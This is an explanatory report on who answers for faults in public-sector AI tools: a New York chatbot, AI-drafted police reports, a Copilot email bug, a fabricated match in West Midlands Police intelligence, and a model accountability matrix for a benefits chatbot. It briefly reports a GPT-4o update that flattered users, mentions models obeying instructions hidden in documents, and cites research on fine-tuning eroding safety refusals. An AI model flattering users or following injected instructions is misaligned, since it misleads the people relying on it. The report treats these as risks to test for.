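In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible budget saving of about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that one of his advisers had found it through the newsroom's own stories. The city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first of those stories. Mamdani blamed the previous administration, mainly for wasting money. He hasn't given up on AI, and City & State's *Mamdani's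 government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes calls on him both to expand the city's use of it and to restrict it.

From March 2024 the city had a published list of the chatbot's wrong answers and could have taken the chatbot offline in an afternoon, but it had no incentive to. Adams had presented the chatbot as a breakthrough, so closing it would have been embarrassing, and the consequences of a wrong answer fell on whoever followed it.

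### Draft One and the missing first draft

Axon, which makes body cameras for police, also sells Draft One, a tool that writes police reports. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a version of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a draft with bracketed gaps for missing details. The officer corrects the draft and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it. In the standard wording, the officer also declares that they are willing to testify to the report's accuracy. The duty to catch errors therefore formally belongs to the officer.

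In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One, Axon's AI tool for drafting police reports, did not keep the original draft. Once an officer had copied the text into a report and closed the window, nobody could tell which words came from the AI.

Suppose a suspect keeps saying "yeah" to show that he is listening, and an AI-drafted police report has him agreeing with the officer's account. In court, a defence lawyer would want to know whether the software misread the conversation or the officer changed the text. A police chief would want to know how often officers correct such mistakes, or whether they correct anything.

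Axon deliberately chose not to keep drafts. Its product manager told a police audience that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. He added that they wouldn't have to worry about extra copies circulating, which is an advantage when reports contain sensitive information. A colleague argued that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version.

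EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, while a word-processed report has only one. That seems right, because the police need to measure Draft One's accuracy and the first draft is its output, whereas a sentence an officer abandons is of little interest to anyone else.

Other records were also limited. The logs showed when an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but EFF found no way to export a list of all AI-written reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they couldn't produce one. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the wording. Axon, like Microsoft with its Exchange Online logs, had the records its customers needed to monitor their own use. It tracked which reports used Draft One, and it exported the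 data for a Colorado police department that was struggling with a journalist's request.

Axon offers some safeguards against careless review. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a department can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. It can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and for incidents with an arrest. The inserted sentences and required edits make it harder to submit a draft unread, but an officer could make these changes and still miss the misleading "yeah". EFF found that a bug had let officers get around such safeguards at least three times.

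The investigation found that the drafts had not been kept. It did not identify a particular false report that led to a conviction, but an auditor would have had great difficulty finding one without the drafts. EFF blamed Axon for the design, while some prosecutors put pressure on the police instead. The prosecutor's office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any police narrative written with AI.

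### What California made police keep

California responded with SB 524, a law signed in October 2025. The text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 524*, requires a police agency to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The agency must also record who used the AI and which footage the AI processed, and the report must disclose that AI helped write it.

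An earlier version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft. A police lobbying group told KVPR (2025), a California radio station, that this would have burdened short-staffed forces and exposed them to broad liability. Keeping only the first draft is a sensible compromise, because comparing it with the signed report shows what changed.

California law makes the police responsible for keeping drafts, although Axon controls the software. Axon responded by announcing that, from December 2025, agencies would have an option to retain the original draft. The option is available only in the United States and is off by default. Axon says this avoids storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies. That concern is reasonable in other states, but a California agency that leaves the option off could be breaking the law.

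Even with the option on, an agency can lose drafts too early, because a second setting deletes each draft when the agency deletes the related footage. Axon warns agencies that keep reports longer than footage not to use this setting.

Even with a retained draft, a reader can't always tell whether a detail came from the officer or the software. Officers can dictate or type extra details before Draft One writes anything, and the system logs whether they added something but doesn't store what they added. If the draft mentions a threatening gesture that nobody described on the recording, either the officer or the model could have added it.

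The user guide describes a new report that lists Draft One use across a whole department. This deals with one of EFF's complaints, and police chiefs can now at least find out how many of their officers' reports began as AI drafts.

### Confidential emails in Copilot

Microsoft sells an AI assistant called Copilot with its office software. Organisations can label emails as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing them. In early 2026 this control failed. Willing (2026) reported in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that Copilot's chat feature had been summarising labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where customers had set the policy correctly.

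Microsoft and its customers shared this control, and the division of duties was unusually clear. The customer is responsible for choosing the labels and the policy, and these customers had done so. Microsoft is responsible for making Copilot follow both.

Microsoft dated the discovery to 21 January, and Willing's report appeared on 19 February. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reported that the company had deployed a fix and was still monitoring the problem. The fault could have begun well before anyone detected it, so these dates don't establish how long it lasted.

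Microsoft informed customers through a notice to administrators, the people who manage the software. Whoever handles data protection at a public body would have had to learn of the fault from an administrator who read the notice and passed it on, or from the press. To decide whether to tell anyone, that person would need to know when the fault began and whose emails Copilot had processed, which the discovery date alone doesn't show. Login.gov's customers needed the same kind of information when GSA withdrew its claim.

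The harm was probably limited in most cases, since the emails were in users' own folders and the summaries would normally have gone to people who could already read the emails. But a sent email often includes the messages it replies to, so Copilot may also have processed confidential text from other people.

A public body could have caught this fault with very little effort. Once a month, somebody could have saved a labelled email containing an invented phrase and then asked Copilot about the phrase. They would have needed to repeat the test in every folder, because the fault didn't affect inboxes and a test there would have been falsely reassuring.

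### A football match that never took place

In November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. West Midlands Police had advised keeping the visiting fans away, fearing a repeat of violence in Amsterdam a year earlier. The intelligence behind this advice included a 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and the London club West Ham that never took place. The police could have found the error by checking a list of fixtures.

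The force didn't catch the error before giving its advice. It emerged as people outside the force examined the decision. According to the news report *Deny, deny, admit*, police in Amsterdam also objected that the force had greatly exaggerated the Maccabi fans' behaviour there. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, denied to MPs in December 2025 and again in early January 2026 that the force had used AI. He attributed the West Ham mistake to one individual.

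Later that month Guildford corrected his evidence. The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) quotes his admission that the match "arose as a result of a use of Microsoft Copilot". The force suspended the tool.

The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs that she had lost confidence in Guildford. John Fox, a lecturer in police studies, explained in The Conversation that she could not dismiss him and had announced that she would seek the power to do so. Guildford retired soon afterwards. PC Gamer's *UK police chief resigns over AI intel embarrassment* reported that he blamed a political and media frenzy.

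In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. It has not announced any findings against them.

The force was responsible for checking the intelligence, whatever software its staff used. Guildford, the chief constable, may not have known about Copilot when he first spoke to MPs. But Thompson would not excuse that kind of ignorance, because Guildford had about a month between the two hearings to find out where the match had come from. If staff had been required to note any use of AI in an intelligence report, he would have known in December.

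Copilot explains only part of the affair. The Dutch objections were to a more important part of the advice, which nobody has traced to AI. Guildford's two denials to Parliament probably did him more harm than the invented match.

### Who found the faults and who was blamed

| Case | Who had the duty | Who exposed the fault | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York chatbot | The city | Journalists and a housing specialist | The previous mayor's administration |
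| Draft One | Officers, to check drafts; no one, at first, to keep them | EFF | Axon |
| Copilot labels | Microsoft | Microsoft, in its notice | Microsoft |
| West Midlands | The police force | Outsiders examining the ban | The chief constable; four others are under investigation |
| Air Canada | The airline | A passenger | The airline |

When a tool gave false information that somebody relied on, or could have, the blame went to the organisation that issued the answer under its name. Suppliers took the blame in two cases, both involving how the product worked, which customers couldn't change.

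The deployers' own monitoring doesn't seem to have exposed any of these faults, even though New York had a feedback form, the police had officers' signatures and West Midlands had a chain of command. Outsiders did better with very simple methods, partly because they had no stake in the tools' success.

However, these four cases can't show how often public-sector AI fails, because they were included only after something went wrong and became public. They leave out chatbots that answer correctly and public bodies that find a fault in testing and fix it before launch. They also can't establish that outsiders usually find the faults, since a problem that a department's own staff notice and quietly correct may never be reported.

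Incident databases rely heavily on the same news stories, so they may not provide the larger sample they seem to offer. Their descriptions of blame also need careful reading. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the ban to false information from Copilot and leaves out the Dutch objections. The summary is AI-generated, so a researcher who counted such entries to find out who is responsible for AI failures would partly be measuring how a model condensed the press coverage.

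A more reliable estimate would come from starting with a list of public bodies, as Oskrochi and colleagues did with the NHS, and asking each one which AI tools it uses and what faults it has recorded. Even then, bodies that never look for faults would report the fewest.

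## A worked division for a benefits chatbot

A hypothetical benefits agency runs a chatbot that answers 40,000 questions a month. A contractor built it on a foundation model that the agency rents through a cloud host. As with GOV.UK Chat, the software finds passages in official guidance and the model writes an answer from them. The chatbot doesn't decide claims, but a wrong answer can cost people money if it leads them to miss a deadline or never apply.

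The matrix below assigns each duty to one accountable party, though others may do some of the work. It also lists the evidence that party must give the agency, and what the agency does or what consequences it faces if the evidence is missing. An asterisk marks a duty that remains a problem whichever party is accountable for it.

| Duty | Accountable | Evidence owed | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
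| Test the model for dangerous capabilities and general behaviour | Model provider | Results for the exact version in use | Don't adopt that version |
| Test answers against the agency's rules, before launch and after each change | Agency | Marked answers to at least 300 random questions | Don't launch, or stay on the old version |
| Announce changes to the model* | Host | Version name with every answer; 30 days' notice | Run a few test questions daily to detect changes |
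| Keep the guidance correct | Agency | Date of each page's last check | Stop answering from that page |
| Keep conversations and version names for 12 months | Contractor | An old conversation, retrieved on request each month | Suspend the chatbot until logging works |
| Review conversations for wrong answers | Agency | Monthly count of errors and of answers read | Switch off the riskiest topics |
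| Reply to the host's queries about misuse | Contractor | Reply to a monthly test message | The host may suspend access |
| Switch off a topic or return to an old version | Agency | Timed practice every quarter | Run the chatbot only in office hours |
| Repair a fault in the model* | Model provider | Cause, start date and versions affected | Stay on the old version or change models |
| Warn other deployers* | Model provider | Copy of the warning | Warn the public bodies the agency knows |
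| Find and compensate misled claimants* | Agency | Number found, contacted and paid | Claimants have to complain or appeal |
| Replace the model before it retires | Contractor | Retirement date and a tested replacement | The chatbot closes and the phone lines get busier |

### What each party can test

Only the model provider can thoroughly test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. This testing requires specialists and sometimes a version of the model without its safeguards, which no provider is likely to give a benefits agency. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that some of the danger scores Anthropic publishes are the highest from several internal versions, including ones with safeguards removed.

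The provider should also test general behaviour, such as whether the model flatters users or obeys instructions hidden in a document, because it can retrain the model if the results are bad. The agency needs to see the results but has little reason to repeat all the tests.

The agency has to test whether the chatbot's answers are correct under the agency's own rules. A provider could test its model on benefits questions, but it wouldn't have the chatbot's instructions, the retrieved guidance or caseworkers to mark the answers. The contractor can run the test, but caseworkers should mark the answers, since a contractor that gets paid at launch has a reason to mark generously.

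Suppose the agency picks 300 questions at random from those claimants ask, and the caseworkers find no wrong answers. If the true error rate were 1%, each answer would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make a clean result less likely. The agency can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

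Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* random trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

| Random questions, all answered correctly | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong answers a month at that limit |
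|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |

So the chatbot could answer all 300 test questions correctly and still give almost 400 wrong answers a month. One wrong answer among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the agency would need roughly 470 questions with only one error to bring the limit back to 1%.

The result is also a poor guide to accuracy for small groups of claimants. If 2% of questions come from carers, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. Six correct answers out of six are compatible with an error rate of up to 39% for carers, so the agency needs a separate sample for any group that a mistake would seriously harm.

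### Why an update reopens the question

The 300 answers are evidence about the version the agency tested. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the fault.

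That update went to ChatGPT, so it would not have reached a chatbot built on a fixed version of the model. But the same fault could easily harm claimants. Someone who writes "I can keep my full housing benefit if my son moves in, can't I?" might be told yes even if that is wrong. The agency should include questions with false assumptions in its tests, and shouldn't assume the provider has already looked for the problem.

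*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of questions and a fresh one. The fixed set lets the agency compare the old and new versions. The fresh set matters because the contractor has probably adjusted the chatbot until it passed the old questions, so an error-free run on those no longer supports the 1% limit. *RADE* also proposes measuring how often the new version produces a different kind of outcome, such as refusing a question that the old version answered. If that happens with 12 of the 300 questions, the rate is 4%, and a caseworker should read those 12 first. This measure would miss an answer that now gives the wrong amount, so someone still has to check what the answers say.

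Fine-tuning (training the model further on the agency's own examples) can also weaken the provider's safety work. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on harmless questions and answers, and in every case the models then complied with more harmful requests. Two runs that differed only in their random starting point could comply with 73% or 82% of such requests. *SafeTune* (2026) reports lower refusal scores for 15 of 16 fine-tuned models, and *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically trained model did worse than the original model on every safety measure tested.

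The size of the effect is hard to predict for a large commercial model. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that conclusions can change with the choice of safety test and of the software that scores it. Refusing harmful requests is also a different skill from explaining housing benefit. Still, whoever fine-tunes the model should have to repeat the general safety tests as well as the benefits questions. An agency can usually avoid fine-tuning by adding a new rule to the guidance that the chatbot retrieves.

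### Changes nobody announces

The agency may not know when to retest. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a hosted model can start behaving differently without any change to its version or address. Providers also design some model names to point to the newest version. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over 19 months.

The contract should therefore specify a fixed model version where the host offers one. This helps a good deal but doesn't cover everything around the model. For example, Microsoft's Azure adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't have, and a host could change such a filter without changing the model.

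The agency can't fully verify the version either. Using only public information, Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine model providers they examined gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the published safety tests. Better evidence is technically possible, because Replicate, one of the hosts in the study, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents. Until other hosts do something similar, the agency has to trust what the host tells it about the version, which is why the row on announcing changes has an asterisk.

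A cheap check for model changes can reduce that dependence. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests one token of text from a model and records the probabilities the model gives to different tokens. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that something has changed. Hourly checks on 189 services over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. The method costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for one based on standard test questions. It works only where a service reveals the probabilities, and it can't show whether the answers got worse, but the agency could use it to decide when to run its 300 questions again.

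### Who sees the conversations

A benefits question can reveal an illness, a debt or a violent partner. The agency's hosting arrangement determines which companies can see it.

| Arrangement | Which supplier keeps conversations | Who there may see them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct from OpenAI, standard terms | OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI, to enforce its policies |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure | Microsoft, for samples that its checks flag | Authorised Microsoft staff |
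| Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon Bedrock | None | Nobody |
| Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon, for up to 30 days | Amazon staff, if its checks flag them |
| Zero data retention | None | Nobody, though automated checks can still run |

OpenAI may keep its logs longer if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people from harm. Microsoft doesn't make conversations on Azure available to OpenAI, and approved customers can switch off storage and human review. On Bedrock, AWS runs its own copies of the models in accounts that the model providers can't access. Buying through a host therefore tends to keep claimants' questions away from the company that trained the model. As with GOV.UK Chat, the agency has to send the provider any wrong answers it wants investigated.

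A better model can come with different privacy terms. Some misuse shows up only across many requests, so Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention by default for its strongest models on every platform. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.2 among these models. An agency that moves from Opus 4.8 to a Fable model for better answers therefore also changes who holds claimants' questions. An agency on AWS is unlikely to make this change by accident, because AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS blocks requests to Fable 5 and 5.1 until the customer permits retention and review.

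The terms have also changed quickly. In April 2026 AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described the checks as automated, with no human review. By November its European edition allowed Amazon staff to review flagged Fable conversations. Securosis, a security research firm, accused AWS of breaking its promise that model providers would never see customers' data. AWS now says it doesn't share conversations with model providers. The agency should check the terms whenever it changes models, and may need to update its privacy notice too.

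With zero data retention, the agency's own log may be the only record of what the chatbot told people. OpenAI must approve zero data retention and can withdraw it for a particular model and customer after giving written notice.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company is introducing for its strongest models. Customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software will search the data for serious misuse and send warnings for the customer's staff to review. That would suit an agency with sensitive data, but the agency would need staff to review the warnings.

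Amazon emails queries about suspected misuse to the address on the customer's account, and it can suspend access if nobody replies. Benefits questions sometimes mention violence or self-harm, so a false alarm is quite possible, and the agency could then lose its chatbot because an email went unread.

### What a 1% sample catches

None of these supplier checks covers wrong benefits advice, so the agency has to look for it. It can do this by reading a random 1% of conversations, or 400 a month. At five minutes each, that takes about 33 hours, which most agencies can spare.

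Each wrong answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being in the sample. So even if caseworkers recognise every wrong answer they read, they catch only one in 100 on average. If they recognise only half, they catch one in 200.

The sample is still useful for estimating the overall error rate. At a rate of 1%, the chatbot gives 400 wrong answers a month and the caseworkers should find about four. But they could easily find two or seven by chance, so they would need several months to notice a modest rise in the error rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the chatbot would give 40 wrong answers a month, and in two months out of three the caseworkers would find none.

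The agency should therefore spend some of its time on conversations where errors are more likely or more harmful. When a rule changes, caseworkers could read every answer about it for the first week. They could also look at conversations in which someone asks the same question twice, and at every complaint. They should count these separately from the random sample, because including conversations chosen for their likely errors would make the chatbot look worse than it is.

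### From complaint to repair

Suppose carers can backdate a claim by three months but most claimants can't. The contractor has used a model name that points to the newest version. A new version writes shorter answers and often leaves out the exception for carers.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The host starts serving the new version under the old name |
| Thursday, 10:00 | An advice charity complains that the chatbot told a carer she couldn't backdate her claim |
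| 10:40 | A caseworker asks the question ten times and gets seven wrong answers |
| 11:00 | The agency replaces answers about backdating with fixed text and a phone number |
| 11:30 | The contractor saves the logs and sends the host and model provider the ten test answers |
| 14:00 | The contractor finds from the logs that the version changed on Monday |
| 16:00 | The contractor returns to the old version and reruns the test questions |
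| Friday, 12:00 | Caseworkers approve the results and the agency restores the topic |
| Friday, 15:00 | The agency warns other benefits bodies and asks the provider to warn its customers |
| The next Wednesday | The agency contacts the carers it can identify and publishes a notice |
| Three weeks later | The provider offers a corrected version, which the agency tests before switching |

The agency acts at 11:00, before anyone knows whether the guidance, the application or the model is at fault. The test answers contain no personal data, so the contractor can send them to the provider at once. Any legal deadline for reporting the incident keeps running during this work.

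By then the chatbot has answered about 4,100 questions since Monday morning. If 2% were from carers asking about backdating and seven in ten of those got the wrong answer, the agency has misled about 57 people. A random 1% sample would have had a 44% chance of including any of those wrong answers, and caseworkers might not have read the sample until the end of the month.

OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update took longer. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours. The agency can switch back faster because it is changing one application, but only if the host still offers the old version. Otherwise it has to keep the topic switched off, adjust its own instructions, or move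 to another model it has already tested.

The duty to repair the model is harder to enforce. The provider might reasonably reply that the new version is working as intended, since many customers want shorter answers. Leaving out the exception is a serious error under this agency's rules, but it may not be a fault in the model. Even if the matrix makes the provider accountable for a repair, the two sides may still disagree about whether one is due.

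Warning other deployers has the same difficulty. The agency doesn't know who else uses the model. The host and the provider know their own customers, but can't tell which ones rely on an exception that a shorter answer might leave out. A provider also has a commercial reason not to publicise a problem. A mailing list shared by benefits agencies would probably work better, because its members would recognise the danger immediately.

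The agency has a duty to compensate carers who lost money, because it gave the advice. At £80 a week, a carer who fails to backdate a claim by 13 weeks loses £1,040. The agency can trace carers who signed in, but may never find those who asked anonymously. Making everyone sign in would help, but it would put some people off and collect more personal data. A fairer approach is to publish the wrong answer and the dates it was given, then accept late claims from carers who say they saw it, without asking for a screenshot. With about 57 people affected, a few undeserved payments would cost little.

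If a carer has missed the legal time limit because of the chatbot, the agency may also need a special power to pay her. It should find out before launch whether it has one. Whether it can recover the money from the contractor, host or provider depends on their contracts, but the carer shouldn't have to wait for her payment while that is settled.

### When the model retires

Even a model that works well will eventually disappear. Suppliers give different amounts of notice.

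| Supplier and type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 30 September to 30 November 2026 |
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | 3 months | GPT-5.3-Codex: 1 October 2026 to 1 April 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Possibly as little as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5-Cyber preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |

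OpenAI allows itself to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It also lists only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and doesn't explain why. An agency that needs six months should therefore write that period into its contract.

The dates can differ for customers of a cloud host. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that Amazon Bedrock sets its own schedule, and that Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its Claude API. Abraham and Bucknall found that Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it on its own service. If the agency rents the model through Bedrock, the contractor in the example should check Bedrock's dates rather than wait for an email from Anthropic.

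Sixty days is enough for a well-prepared agency but tight for any other. Marking 300 answers at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. If the replacement fails, the contractor must adjust the chatbot and the caseworkers must mark a new set of answers. Testing a likely replacement as soon as one becomes available would be safer. The agency should also save the old model's answers for comparison.

Fine-tuned models are a particular risk because OpenAI retires them along with their base models, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers of its self-serve fine-tuning service won't be able to start new training. An agency that relied on that service could lose its fine-tuned model and be unable to train a replacement there.
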